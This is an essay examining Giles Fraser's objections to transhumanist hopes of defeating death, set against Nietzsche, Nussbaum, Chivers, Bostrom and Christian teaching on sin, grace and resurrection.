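# Giles Fraser on transhumanism, death and salvation through technology

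## Before 2020: transhumanism, the Christian hope and Fraser's work on redemption

Giles Fraser is a Church of England priest, writer and broadcaster who objects to one of the main hopes of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and weak cognition. In a column for the opinion website UnHerd, Fraser (2020) complained that transhumanists assume too quickly that the only answer to death is to go on living. He suspects that the wish for more time comes from fear and deepens it. Long before that column, he had spent years on the question of what happens to the desire for salvation when a person stops believing in God, a related problem that did not involve technology.

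Fraser was born in 1964 and became a priest in 1994. He taught philosophy at Wadham College, Oxford, and ran the parish of Putney in south-west London from 2000 to 2009. He was in charge of St Mary's, Newington, in south London, when his UnHerd column appeared in 2020, and he moved to St Anne's, Kew, in 2022. Most people know him from the media. He wrote a weekly column for the Guardian from 2012 to 2017, and on BBC Radio 4 he is a panellist on the Moral Maze, an ethics debate, and presents Beyond Belief, a programme about religion. His parish work matters more to the argument than his broadcasting, because the UnHerd column starts from members of his own congregation.

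### What transhumanists hope for

The hope that matters most for Fraser is an end to ageing. Genealogies of Modernity's *The Heaven of the Transhumanists* quotes Max More, a philosopher who has done much to define the movement, as looking forward to "posthuman" beings who "would no longer suffer from disease, aging, and inevitable death". The word "inevitable" limits the promise, because people who do not have to die still might. The nearer goal is usually called radical life extension, which means lengthening healthy life far beyond the present human maximum, chiefly by stopping or reversing ageing. For people who die too early to benefit there is cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after death in the hope of later revival. More spent most of the 2010s running Alcor, an American cryonics organisation.

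Other transhumanists care more about ability than about lifespan. Seen & Unseen, a Christian online magazine, lists the usual means as drugs such as Ritalin for concentration, genetic changes, and prostheses that extend what a body can do. The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks the change has already begun. In *Blank and Pitiless*, a review of Fuller's work, Frodeman (2020) explains that Fuller counts artificial hips, cochlear implants, stents, blood pressure pills and smartphones as signs that people in rich countries are already partly transhuman. Governments also fund scientific research without naming any point at which it should stop, so on this view society has adopted the transhumanist programme without admitting it. The argument is clever, because it makes it awkward for a critic with a pacemaker to object, but it is a bit hasty. A new hip restores an ability the patient used to have,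 and someone can want that without wanting to live for ever.

The best-known advocate of merging with machines is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has worked for Google. The Dublin Review of Books quotes his promise that once people merge with technology "we will be able to live as long as we want", and reports that he seriously plans to resurrect his dead father. The extreme case is mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Philosophers dispute whether the result would be the same person or only a copy with that person's memories. Unlike ordinary life extension, uploading treats the body as something a person could do without.

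### Sin, grace and the Christian hope

On Ash Wednesday, the first day of Lent, a priest draws a cross in ash on each worshipper's forehead. A priest writing for Seen & Unseen gives the full words spoken, which begin with a reminder of death, "Remember you are dust and to dust you shall return", followed immediately by an instruction to turn away from sin.

In Christian teaching, sin is a condition of estrangement from God, and bad behaviour results from it. The thesis *Nietzsche, Sin and Redemption* calls this "existential sin" and treats it as a way in which people understand themselves, one with deep roots in Christian theology. A person can give up lying by trying hard, but effort does not end an estrangement from God. Christians therefore see salvation, God's rescue of people from sin and death, as a matter of grace, God's unearned gift. In *Redeeming Nietzsche*, Fraser (2002) quotes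 Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazis hanged in 1945, who argued that if grace were subject to human standards of good and evil, people would have a claim on God.

The Christian view of what happens to the dead is harder to state, because for most of Christian history it has combined two ideas. Plato taught that the soul outlives the body and is better off without it. The creeds profess the resurrection of the body, in which the dead really are dead until God raises them as whole people. In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul compares their new life to a plant growing from a buried seed. Many Christians have believed both ideas, with the soul waiting somewhere for its body. Fraser has little patience with the Platonic idea. In *On the Genealogy of Morals*, written for a Guardian series on Nietzsche, Fraser (2008) stressed that Christianity began as a Jewish peasant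 religion with no metaphysics at all, and that Platonic philosophy displaced much of its Jewish core after Rome took over the faith.

Christians hope for eternal life, but they disagree about what it is. It might mean endless time, a changed way of living, or both. Paul tells the Romans that present sufferings are nothing beside a glory still to come, which sounds like something in the future. John's Gospel defines eternal life as knowing God, which sounds like something a person could have now. Theologians call the teaching about the last things (death, resurrection, judgement and the world to come) eschatology.

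### An atheist looking for salvation

*Redeeming Nietzsche* grew out of Fraser's doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, "Holy Nietzsche: Experiments in Redemption" (1999), most of which he wrote as a junior parish priest in Walsall. Fraser reads Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) as a man preoccupied with salvation, even though Nietzsche called Christianity "the one immortal blemish of mankind" and most people remember him for announcing the death of God.

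Fraser's case starts with Nietzsche's childhood. Nietzsche's father, a Lutheran pastor, died when the boy was five, and the family raised him in Pietism, a Protestant movement of inward devotion and personal conversion. Fraser argues that Nietzsche's religion began with the question of how people are saved, whereas a modern atheist begins by asking whether God exists, and that Nietzsche kept asking how people are saved after he lost his belief in God. The phrase "experiments in redemption" describes each of Nietzsche's big ideas as an attempt to get what Christians get from salvation, but without a savior.

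Nietzsche's early experiment was art. In Greek legend the satyr Silenus tells a king that the best thing for human beings is never to have been born, and the next best is to die soon. Nietzsche took this seriously, and in *The Birth of Tragedy* he argued that tragic drama lets an audience look at the horror of life without despairing, because Dionysus, the god of intoxication, keeps the horror in view while Apollo gives it a beautiful form.

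Nietzsche later attacked the Christian idea of salvation itself. He accused the church of teaching people to despise merely human life so that God would look like the rescuer or, as Fraser puts it, of spreading self-hatred "simply in order to sell itself as the cure". Losing belief doesn't undo the damage, because people who have learnt to expect rescue from outside will either despair when God goes or replace him with something else. Fraser suggests nationalism and capitalism as replacements, each with a question mark. In a passage of the Guardian series that The Rumpus' *Nietzsche and a Reverend Walk into a Blog…* (2009) reprints, he adds moral and environmental programmes and sums up what Nietzsche offered as "salvation from salvation itself".

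Yet Nietzsche also looked forward to the *Übermensch*, or "overman", a "redeeming man" who would give the earth its purpose back. Several Nietzsche scholars find this embarrassing, because there is no reason to wait for a redeemer if people do not need redeeming. Some of them treat such passages as irony or a relapse. Fraser thinks the passages are central because he thinks Nietzsche was always writing about redemption.

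Fraser counts eternal recurrence as probably the high point of the whole series. A demon comes in the night and tells you that you will live this same life again, in every detail, innumerable times. Do you curse the demon or bless it? Fraser asks why eternity is needed here. By Leibniz's principle, things with all their properties in common are one and the same thing, so infinitely many identical lives add nothing to a single one.

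His answer borrows from the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote about the "unbearable lightness" of a life in which nothing seems to matter. Belief in divine judgement had given weight to every human choice. Nietzsche wanted to restore that weight without God, and he used the demon to make each person the only judge of their own life. Fraser compares the demon to the Gospel image of the thief in the night, which is about being ready now. Both stories, he says, depend on what the Greeks called *kairos*, the moment for decision, as opposed to *chronos*, the time that clocks measure. Some commentators had likened eternal recurrence to the Christian idea of eternal life, but Fraser dismisses the likeness as superficial. He is interested in the pressure eternity puts on the present moment, and hardly at all in the number of years.

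### Where the attempt fails

Fraser wants to defeat Nietzsche on Nietzsche's own terms, which require a person to look at the whole of life, including its horror, and still affirm it. Calling Nietzsche's philosophy wicked would not work, because he had already explained away talk of evil as resentment. Fraser borrows the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between evil as blame and evil as lament, the cry of someone in pain, and claims that Nietzsche never properly hears the lament.

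Fraser's test case is Auschwitz, and he calls what Nietzsche misses "shit". He means the word literally at first. Terrence Des Pres, a writer on the death camps, had described how guards used excrement to degrade prisoners before killing them. Fraser likes the word partly because no philosopher can turn it into a respectable technical term. The other half of his argument is Kundera's definition of kitsch as the absolute denial of shit. Kitsch in this sense is a picture of the world with the afflicted taken out, and has little to do with bad taste. Fraser gives the example of a newspaper that removed a girl in a wheelchair from a photograph of the England cricket team celebrating a victory. His larger example is Hitler's dream of a clean and wholesome nation, and he tentatively defines the Holocaust as "the implementation of genocide for the purposes of salvation".

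Nietzsche hated crowds and sentimentality and accused Wagner of more or less this fault, but Fraser charges Nietzsche himself with a highbrow version of it. Nietzsche praises the body but shows no interest in food or housing. His idea of suffering owes a lot to Goethe's Werther, a well-off young man who kills himself over a girl. Zarathustra, the prophet of Nietzsche's best-known book, meets fools, cripples and disappointed people on his travels, but never anything like real brutality. Fraser writes that Nietzsche looked into the pit and saw emptiness, while people since have seen piles of bodies.

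Kundera thought Christianity did no better, but Fraser replies that the crucifixion is the least kitsch thing imaginable, since there God meets the filth and horror directly. He rejects, however, the very common account of salvation taught by Anselm and Calvin, in which Jesus's death was a sacrifice that atoned for human sin. He follows the French thinker René Girard, who saw sacrifice as a way for communities to unload their violence onto a victim. Fraser concludes that Jesus "re-invents salvation as forgiveness". In the Guardian series, Fraser also argues that Nietzsche, who wanted to be born again out of his own resources, ended up cut off from other people and from anything they might have given him.

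Reviewers disagreed about the book. Oliver Davies, in the Church Times, found it refreshing. David van Dusen (2009), in *The Pious Origins of Nietzsche's Immoralism*, thought the descriptive chapters fairly methodical and the polemical ones "slovenly". He criticised as inane the sentence in which Fraser calls shit a sacrament, and as hysterical a passage that likens Nietzsche's ecstatic "yes" to the Nuremberg rallies. He also doubted the book's foundations, arguing that Fraser has no historically sound idea of what Pietism was and neglects Nietzsche's early essays and the theological critics Nietzsche read and knew.

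Some of these criticisms are more damaging than others. If Fraser is wrong about Pietism, he loses his explanation of where Nietzsche got the question of salvation. His complaint about Zarathustra survives, since anyone can check the book for the brutality he says is missing. The Nuremberg comparison deserves the criticism, and Fraser half concedes this a chapter later when he says that nobody would have opposed the Nazi cult of the people more fiercely than Nietzsche. Van Dusen does not press a further difficulty. Fraser admits that philosophy in general deals in abstractions and so cannot take in the suffering of a particular person. In that case, Nietzsche has failed a test that Kant would fail too. Fraser says he is condemning only the use to which Nietzsche put philosophy, which is fair up to a point, but it makes his verdict a weaker refutation than he wants. Scholars have not settled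 the larger question either. Wood (2025) surveys four newer books in *Recent Work on Nietzsche and Religion* and still calls the exact role of religion in Nietzsche's thought far from clear.

### Becoming more fully human

Halfway through the book, Fraser explains what he means by salvation, because he wants to show that a person can hope for it without despising human life. He points to the Exodus, in which God frees slaves, and to Jesus healing the sick. The people saved in these stories remain human. Fraser's main authority is the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who warned Christians against treating finitude, the condition of being limited, vulnerable and certain to die, as a curse or a defect. Barth thought people are saved by becoming more fully human, which for him meant becoming more like Christ.

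Fraser pairs Barth with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a critic of Christian teaching on sin. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers Odysseus immortality and eternal youth if he stays with her, but he chooses to sail home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum thinks he chose well. Part of her argument is that gods who can be anywhere at once, without effort, logically cannot hold a running race, because a race needs runners with limits. Fraser goes further and calls Calypso's offer "one of disguised death".

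Nussbaum does admire one kind of transcendence, which she calls internal. It means going deeper into human life, as a good novelist does, while external transcendence is the attempt to leave human life behind. Fraser agrees with her that nobody can draw the border between the two in advance. An athlete who trains to run faster is pushing at human limits in a way that bothers no one. Fraser then asks about an athlete on drugs, whose body looks less and less like anyone else's, and writes that "the answer is not clear". He raises the same question about medical advances and genetic engineering, having in mind Nietzsche's remark that the overman would have to be bred, but does not answer it.

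## September 2020: why Fraser thinks love needs mortality

Fraser returned to Calypso and Odysseus eighteen years later, in his UnHerd column of 3 September 2020. Britain was in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Fraser begins with two groups in his congregation during lockdown. Some people, often young and single, had no work to get up for and too much time to think. Alone in a room in a shared flat, they wondered what life was for and were terrified by the thought of death. Others, especially mothers of small children, had lost their nurseries and childminders and had no time to think. They looked after other people day and night until they felt, as a mother of three told Fraser, that "there is no me left".

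Fraser counts this as a form of death too, because he thinks people who fear dying are often afraid of losing themselves. He writes that he was still thinking about the mother's remark when he read an article, published by UnHerd the day before, about people who want to live much longer than human bodies allow.

### The man counting Dairy Milks

Its author, the science writer Tom Chivers (2020), says that literally everything makes him think about mortality. Fraser quotes the line but changes "mortality" to "death". When Chivers eats a Dairy Milk, a British chocolate bar, he might wonder if he has already eaten most of the ones he will ever eat, and then try to work it out. This time he had been building dams on a beach with his children, as his father used to do with him, and the gap between the two summers felt much smaller than it should have.

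He had also been reading John Nerst, a blogger who wants a long life but not an endless one, because he thinks a life needs an ending in the way a story does. Nerst's grandmother died about a year before turning 100 and had been saying for years that she was ready. Chivers suspects that plenty of old people feel the same, but he asks how much of that feeling is tiredness from living in a failing body, and whether people would still have had enough if their friends didn't keep dying. Even if almost everyone is ready to die at 90, he would like the few who aren't to have the option of carrying on, for centuries if they want, and he would like it for himself.

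Chivers thinks the science makes this less silly than it sounds. The pattern of certain chemical tags on a person's DNA reveals their age to within 3.6 years, and the tags may also help cause ageing. When one team of scientists switched on a set of rejuvenating genes in mice, the animals' organs failed and they grew tumours. Another team switched the same genes on only at intervals, and those mice seemed to age more slowly, though the team relied on indirect measures and didn't measure how long the mice lived. Chivers still doubts that a treatment will arrive in his lifetime, but he hopes one will come in time for his children, or theirs.

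Fraser wonders whether the exhausted mother would be counting Dairy Milks between wiping chocolate off the sofa, stopping fights and getting the tea ready. He admits that the comparison is unfair, since Chivers was making fun of himself. It is also unfair because Chivers started thinking about mortality as a result of an afternoon spent looking after his children, which Fraser doesn't mention.

### Mrs Zeus and the stair gate

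Fraser explains what the mother has that an immortal would lack by turning to an essay by Martha Nussbaum on why the Greek gods sometimes fall in love with mortals. He gives no title, but he probably means "Transcending Humanity" (1990), her essay on Calypso's offer. Reyes (2022) explains in *Trascendencia inmanente* that Nussbaum wrote it to answer the philosopher Charles Taylor, who had complained that she treated the longing for transcendence mainly as a flight from vulnerability. She grants that people have every reason to want themselves and those they love to escape illness and death. But she argues that a life without limits would have no shape that human beings could recognise as theirs. On her account, the gods cannot hold a running race, and they have no politics because they have no shortages or sufferings to deal with together. She sees them as different from humans but in no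 way better.

Fraser gives a funnier version, in which a Mrs Zeus has a one-year-old who cannot be hurt by a fall, so she doesn't care whether the stair gate is closed. She can calmly have her nails done while her children play with matches and a petrol can. She would never say that there was no "me" left. Fraser concludes that much of what people value in human life, above all sacrificial love, depends on human vulnerability.

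He doesn't number his steps, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. Sacrificial love requires real risk.
2. Only a vulnerable being can run a real risk.
3. So an invulnerable being could not love in this way.
4. A person whom technology had freed from death would be invulnerable.
5. So removing death would remove something that people value.

Premise 4 is not in the column, but Fraser needs it to extend his conclusion from Mrs Zeus to transhumanists.

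Fraser bridges the gap by quoting Chivers. "As Chivers concludes", he writes, an immortality in which you cannot die is probably a curse, like the fate of a ghost who has to wander the earth after everyone it loved has gone. But Chivers wrote this halfway through his piece, as a concession to Nerst, before defending a long and healthy life that he can end when he chooses. Chivers points out that laws against assisted dying would have to be repealed. Near the end of the column, Fraser does recognise the difference, saying that transhumanists want to go on for ever or, failing that, for so long that death comes as a relief, but he doesn't go back to check whether the argument about Mrs Zeus still works.

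### A woman who never ages

A woman who never aged or fell ill, but had the same 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident every year, would live for 2,000 years on average. (The risk is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not a forecast.) Half of a large group of such people would be dead after about 1,386 years. The average is higher than this median because a few very lucky people would live for an extremely long time. Chivers muses about how he might feel at ten thousand, an age that fewer than 1 in 100 of the group would reach.

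This woman can still die saving her child from a burning house. If her child faces the same yearly risk, it has a little under a 1 in 100 chance of dying before it turns eighteen, so it still needs her protection. She also sacrifices more years of life than a mother does now. A forty-year-old who dies in a rescue today gives up perhaps forty years, while the ageless woman gives up 2,000 on average, whatever her age, because her yearly risk of death never rises.

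Fraser could reply that someone with so much to lose would become a coward. Suppose the rescue carries a 1 in 100 chance of death. That risk takes twenty years off the ageless woman's expected life, but less than five months off the ordinary forty-year-old's. Maybe people like her would hardly leave the house. That's a guess about psychology, and it fits Fraser's complaint about fearfulness much better than his argument about love. If it were right, sacrifice would be rarer but still possible, and people would presumably admire it even more.

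So premise 4 is false of radical life extension, and it may even be false of people who cannot die. Nussbaum made an argument very close to the Mrs Zeus example in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994). She wrote that courage is a way of acting in the face of death, and that if children did not need parents to survive, human relationships would become as optional and playful as those of Homer's gods. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, answered that people can also show courage when they risk terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. Parents protect children from injury and misery as well as from death. A child who couldn't die could still suffer burns, so Mrs Zeus would be very wrong to leave it with the petrol can.

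Nussbaum's own earlier wording supports Fischer. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes her as saying that courage requires the risk "of death or of serious damage", so the risk need not be of death. Greek myth doesn't support Fraser here either, since it is hard to call Demeter's behavior in the *Homeric Hymn to Demeter* playful. After Hades carries off her daughter, who is also immortal, the goddess searches the earth for nine days and refuses to eat.

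Fraser might do better to base his argument on time. He says that people sacrifice their time for each other as well as their safety, and time is worth less to someone who has more of it. Twenty years of bringing up children take a quarter of an eighty-year life but only a hundredth of a 2,000-year one. Nussbaum argued something similar in 1994, that people throw themselves into many activities because they cannot choose them indefinitely often. This argument has some force, but a sleepless night would be as long for the ageless mother as for anyone else. Much of the scarcity also comes from the child, who is two years old for only one year, however long its parents live. That is more or less what upset Chivers on the beach, and a cure for ageing wouldn't have given him those summers back.

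The argument about Mrs Zeus does have some force against mind uploading. If an uploaded person kept a recent backup, and the backup were the same person, then by running into a fire they could lose only the days since the last copy, which is close to having nothing at stake. But Chivers does not propose anything like this.

### Nussbaum's second thoughts

By the time Fraser praised her essay as brilliant, Nussbaum had already rejected part of its argument. According to Soifer's (2017) review of the collection *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, Nussbaum criticises the views of "a younger Martha" in one section of her essay there, "The Damage of Death" (2013). A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her new conclusion that "most deaths are bad for people" because they interrupt projects that people cherish. In *Long Long Lives*, an announcement of a lecture at the University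 of Chicago, Nussbaum describes the 1994 attempt to reconcile people to short lives as flawed and calls ancient Greek arguments against immortality "fatally flawed".

She is criticizing the book, not the essay about Calypso, so she may not have changed her mind about Odysseus. But the book contains the passages closest to Fraser's column, which are about courage and parenthood.

She has not become a transhumanist. Soifer reports that she worries that the rich might live for ever by using the poor, or that if everybody lived for ever, the world could not support them and people would have to stop having and raising children. According to the lecture notice, the Roman poet Lucretius had a better argument than her old one: the old have to make way for the young. She says this argument applies to indefinitely long lives as well as to immortality.

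Fraser might have done well to use Lucretius's argument, because unlike the one about Mrs Zeus it applies to what Chivers actually wants, but it isn't decisive. Chivers concedes that a population in which people live for millennia would be like a bath with the plug in and the tap running, and says the transhumanists he knows want to settle other planets. Fischer makes the same reply. A simpler answer is that the problem depends on how many people choose to live that long. If most people felt as Nerst's grandmother did, there would be plenty of room for children. In any case, Lucretius is talking about what the long-lived might take from others, whereas Fraser claimed that they could not love as mortals do.

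### Boredom and the dragon

Fraser says that people who live long enough will want to die, repeating, perhaps without meaning to, a well-known argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams took it from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, a woman who has reached the age of 342 by drinking an elixir of life and is so sick of living that she refuses another dose. Philosophy Now's *Who Wants to Live Forever* summarises the reasoning. An endless life would always need something to make it worth living, but a person with a fixed character will eventually use up everything that interests them. If their character changed enough to keep life fresh, Williams doubted that they would still be the person who had wanted to live on.

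Thomas Nagel jokingly asked in reply whether Williams might simply be "more easily bored than I". He also argued that, given a choice between living for another week and dying in five minutes, he would always choose the week, so he would be glad to live for ever. The New Statesman (2019) objected that someone could choose the extra week every time and still be appalled at the idea of living for ever, perhaps because death gives life some urgency. The objection seems right, but it doesn't count against Chivers, who doesn't want to live for ever and asks only for the weekly choice. Williams's argument doesn't count much against him either, since Makropulos was able to stop taking the elixir.

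Other writers think it is a mistake to make peace with death. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a dragon that demands thousands of people to eat every evening. Nobody can kill it, so people build railways to deliver the victims, and wise men teach that being eaten is natural and that a better life follows. When engineers work out how to build a weapon that could kill the dragon, some of the wise men still object. At a public meeting, a small boy interrupts them to say that the dragon is bad because it ate his grandmother. The king later realises that they could have killed it years earlier.

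Ingemar Patrick Linden argues for much the same conclusion in *The Case Against Death*, without the dragon allegory. The book is one of three that Prospect reviewed in *Billionaires want to abolish death* (2022). Linden calls the acceptance of death "the Wise View" and thinks it is fragile. He maintains that immortals could be noble, and he considers whether wanting to live is a character flaw, which is close to what Fraser suspects.

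The fable isn't quite fair to Fraser, because nobody in it needs the dragon in order to love anyone, and whether love needs death is the point in dispute. But Fraser writes as if wanting more life means being preoccupied with oneself, and the boy is a counterexample, because he wants his grandmother back. The mother of three would surely want her children never to die, for the same reason she keeps the stair gate closed.

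### Is it fear?

Fraser's last charge is a suspicion that the desire for more time is "a kind of fearfulness that deepens our anxiety rather than deals with it". This makes two empirical claims. The first is that the desire comes from fear of death, which a survey could test by measuring whether people who fear death more also support life extension more. The second is that the desire makes the fear worse. To test that, a researcher would have to follow people over time or run an experiment, because people who were already frightened might be more drawn to life extension.

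Opinion polls offer only a little indirect evidence. In *Science & Religion* (2022), the Christian think tank Theos analysed YouGov data and found that 60% of people rejected "scientific immortality" and 19% were in favour. Theos' *Who wants to live forever* (2022) adds that 12% would want cryonics for themselves. In both cases men were keener than women, and the young were keener than the old. If people wanted more life simply because death was close and frightened them, one might expect the old to be the keenest. But Fraser's frightened parishioners were the young ones in shared flats, so the pattern partly fits his account. It would also fit the view that young men just like technology, since the figures don't show how afraid anyone was.

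Chivers has some anxiety about death. He does sums about how many chocolate bars he has left, and admits "I have a problem". But he says he is really scared of dementia and anything else that would incapacitate him. He also gives reasons that have nothing to do with fear. He likes being alive and healthy, and he likes learning about the universe. Even if fear were behind all of it, his wish to live longer wouldn't be foolish, just as it isn't foolish to go for cancer screening out of fear.

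The idea that more time would not help is harder to dismiss. In *Longevity*, the philosopher Douglas MacLean (2024) remarks that the desire to live is one of the few that does not shrink as people get more of what they want. This is an observation, not a research finding, but it sounds true. If it is, someone who dreads death at 80 may well dread it at 800. That doesn't show that the extra 720 years were a mistake, just as getting hungry again doesn't show that the last meal was a mistake.

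Fraser's evidence comes from people he has known. The priest who trained him, who had died a couple of months before the column appeared, once told Fraser that he was totally uninterested in what would happen to him after death, and Fraser believed him. The more the priest gave of himself to other people, the more serene he seemed, and he died as calmly as he had lived. Fraser connects this calm with St Paul's claim that death has lost its sting. He has also seen people smile as they died, and he says he wants what they have.

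A parish priest sees more of dying than most people do, so this testimony is some evidence. But a handful of admirable deaths can't show that self-giving took the fear away, since calm people may find it easier to give. The mother of three in the column had given away nearly everything she had, yet she was worn out and not at all serene, and what she described sounded to Fraser like a kind of death. He accepts that most people feel both the threat to themselves and the pull of caring for others, and that only saints get completely past the fear. He does not explain how an exhausted parent could become as serene as his old boss.

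## Since 2020: eternal life, sin and grace, and whether technology can save

Fraser explains his old boss's serenity by saying that the priest had given himself to other people, and he understands eternal life in the same way. Jesus said that those who lose their life will find it, and Fraser reads this as an invitation to escape the Dairy Milk problem by "dissolving oneself in the love of others". Eternal life in this sense is a way of living in which a person's "centre of gravity" lies outside themselves. They still die, but the prospect of their own death can't trouble them as it used to.

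Fraser therefore agrees with Chivers about cryonics, though probably for a different reason. Chivers wondered whether freezing the dead was "a nerd's version of praying for the afterlife" and decided that it wasn't, presumably because cryonics might actually work. Fraser's reason is that Christians who hope for eternal life aren't asking to avoid dying. This sets him apart from Christian critics who treat transhumanism as a rival religion.

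Cryonics looks more like the Christian resurrection than most transhumanist projects do, because the customer has to die first and then wait for someone else to revive them. Cryonicists tend to reject that description. Many hold that nobody is dead until the brain has decayed too far for its memories ever to be recovered, so a well-frozen customer is more like a patient in a very long coma. On their account, cryonics is a way of avoiding death, so Fraser is right to distinguish it from what he hopes for.

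### Death's sting

Fraser reads Paul's line that death has lost its sting as a claim that people can get beyond "the obsessive anxiety of endless self-preservation". The line comes from 1 Corinthians 15, which is mostly about what will happen to dead bodies. Some of the Corinthians were saying there was no resurrection. Paul replies that in that case Christ did not rise either, and they may as well eat and drink, because tomorrow they will die. He calls death the last enemy that Christ will destroy, and near the end of the chapter he taunts it with "O death, where is thy sting?" But he places death's defeat after the last trumpet, when God has raised the dead in bodies that cannot decay.

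Fraser applies the taunt to the present and leaves out the resurrection of the body, which is a large omission. Paul thought that Christians whose hope was for this life only were the most pitiable people alive, whereas Fraser's old boss, as the column describes him, would have lived well even if nothing came afterwards. Fraser doesn't deny the resurrection, but he doesn't use it in his argument, and he can hardly rely on an immortal soul instead after what he has written about Plato.

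Paul does give Fraser's reading some support. In the same chapter he says that he dies every day, which sounds a lot like the self-giving that Fraser admires. In the verse after the taunt, he explains that the sting of death is sin. If sin is fundamentally a refusal to depend on anyone else, which is roughly how Fraser understands it, then death has already lost some of its sting for people who have stopped clinging to themselves. Fraser doesn't argue this in the column, but it is probably the best way to connect his reading with what Paul wrote.

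Other Christians would still say he has given up too much. Fraser knows their case, because on 6 August 2024 he presented an episode of the BBC's *Beyond Belief* about one of them, the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann. Moltmann was a teenager with an anti-aircraft battery in Hamburg when Allied bombing caused the firestorm of July 1943, and he began developing his ideas in a prisoner-of-war camp in Scotland. He believed that God suffers with people, which is close to what Fraser wrote about the crucifixion and Auschwitz.

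But in *Theology of Hope* (1964), Moltmann criticised the older theologian Rudolf Bultmann for moving the last things out of the future and into each person's moment of decision. Fraser does something similar in his column, as he did in his book on Nietzsche. Moltmann insisted on a real future in which God raises the dead, and he thought that people who expect it become less willing to put up with death and suffering now. On this point he is arguably closer to the boy who hated the dragon than to Fraser.

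### Self-fixers

Fraser's column also never mentions the Christian God, though it mentions the Greek gods. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus promises life to those who lose it "for my sake", but Fraser leaves out those three words. He may not have meant much by the omission, since Jesus also says in Matthew that whatever people do for the hungry and the sick they do for him. Still, an atheist could accept nearly everything in the column, and Fraser has criticised another writer for exactly that.

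The other writer is Jordan Peterson, the Canadian psychologist whose *12 Rules for Life* (2018) tells young men to become strong and competent. In an UnHerd column, Fraser admires much of Peterson's work but complains that he doesn't give God "any work to do". He compares Peterson with Pelagius, a theologian from Britain who impressed fashionable Romans in the late fourth century. Pelagius taught that God had given people moral rules and the freedom to keep them, so they had no excuse. Augustine thought this hopelessly naive. Fraser says telling people to keep the rules is a bit like telling an alcoholic to stop drinking. The advice is sound, but the alcoholic will probably fail again and again. Augustine concluded that people cannot fix themselves and only God can save them. Fraser agrees and calls Christianity "training in dependency".

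In a Guardian column partly reprinted in Episcopal Café's *Original sin = original helplessness*, Fraser says that original sin is less a moral idea than an existential one. He says that people are broken and commonly feel it, and that salvation is the kind of fixing God promises. He finds a similar idea in Freud, who traced morality back to the helplessness of infants. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *Facing Our Fragility* (2013), he describes the human reaction to this helplessness as a "striving for omnipotence". He adds that he was learning in therapy not to find his own helplessness intolerable and, on good days, even to see it as what keeps him "porous to the world and others".

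None of this is about technology, and Fraser wrote at least some of it years before the column on transhumanism. The Peterson column describes a rescue that only God can provide, which is more or less what theologians mean by "grace", though Fraser doesn't use the word there. But the pieces suggest an argument that he could make about technology. A machine might cure ageing or improve memory, but if the deepest human problem is that people can't bear to depend on anyone, giving them more control won't solve it. It may make the problem worse, because they will have fewer occasions to learn to depend on others.

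The same argument would explain how the exhausted mother of three could become serene. She would have to learn to receive, from God and presumably also from people who can help with childcare. Giving away still more of herself would not work, because nobody becomes serene by effort.

The argument gives nobody a reason to oppose a cure for ageing, since antibiotics leave sin in place too and Christians take them. It works only against people who expect technology to save them in the Christian sense, and it isn't clear how many transhumanists do. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* presents the hopes of Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to human survival, as a case of technology becoming "the means of our salvation". Ord does write of a chance "to literally save our world", but he means getting through a dangerous period and then flourishing. He doesn't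 promise to end anyone's estrangement from God.

Fraser's picture of sin as a wound raises a bigger difficulty. A critic in The Aquila Report, responding to a version of the idea that Fraser gave on Thought for the Day, Radio 4's short religious slot, prefers the older teaching that babies are born sinful by nature. The critic and Fraser agree that people can't cure themselves. But because medicine can treat wounds and can't provide the forgiveness that guilt needs, Fraser's gentler account is more open to a technological reply. Doctors prescribe naltrexone to alcoholics, Fraser's own example, and on average it modestly reduces heavy drinking. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have proposed going much further by looking for biological ways to make people less selfish.

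Fraser could answer that a pill may stop the drinking without changing whatever made the person drink. Perhaps so, but if he says this about every successful treatment, nobody could ever find out whether he was wrong. He has also said that therapy helped him, and therapy is a human technique. His best reply is that when therapy works, it works through a relationship with another person, and that learning to rely on someone isn't the same as having a part replaced. That seems right only if the relationship is what helps, and psychotherapy researchers still disagree about how much it contributes.

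### Is transhumanism Christianity in disguise?

Some critics say that transhumanism grew out of Christianity, others that it resembles Christianity, and others that it is bad theology. People often conflate these claims, but a critic can hold one without the others. Fraser's column supports only the claim that transhumanism is bad theology, and only in the mild sense that transhumanists have misunderstood what would free a person from death. He partly rejects the claim of resemblance by denying that cryonics is a kind of prayer.

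Other writers, not Fraser, argue that transhumanism descends from Christianity. In a doctoral thesis from York University in Toronto, Michael Sherbert (2024) describes it as "a survival of Christian religious ideology" presented in scientific terms. He says the inheritance includes the elimination of death, the sacredness of human life and the idea that human beings are like God, and he thinks some of it is good and some dangerous. The philosopher John Gray, an atheist, told part of this history in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), named after the Soviet committee in charge of Lenin's corpse. One committee member, Leonid Krasin, tried to keep the body refrigerated and believed that scientists would one day be able to raise the dead.

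There are direct links as well. Nikolai Fedorov, a devout nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian, taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect its ancestors by scientific means. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, admired the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. Teilhard thought evolution was heading for an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ.

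Christianity is certainly one source of transhumanism, but it is harder to show that the wish to defeat death came from there. The Epic of Gilgamesh, which is much older than Christianity, describes a search for a plant that restores youth, and Chinese emperors drank elixirs in the hope of living forever. Transhumanists are more likely to have inherited from Christianity the idea that history runs in one direction and ends in a transformation of everything.

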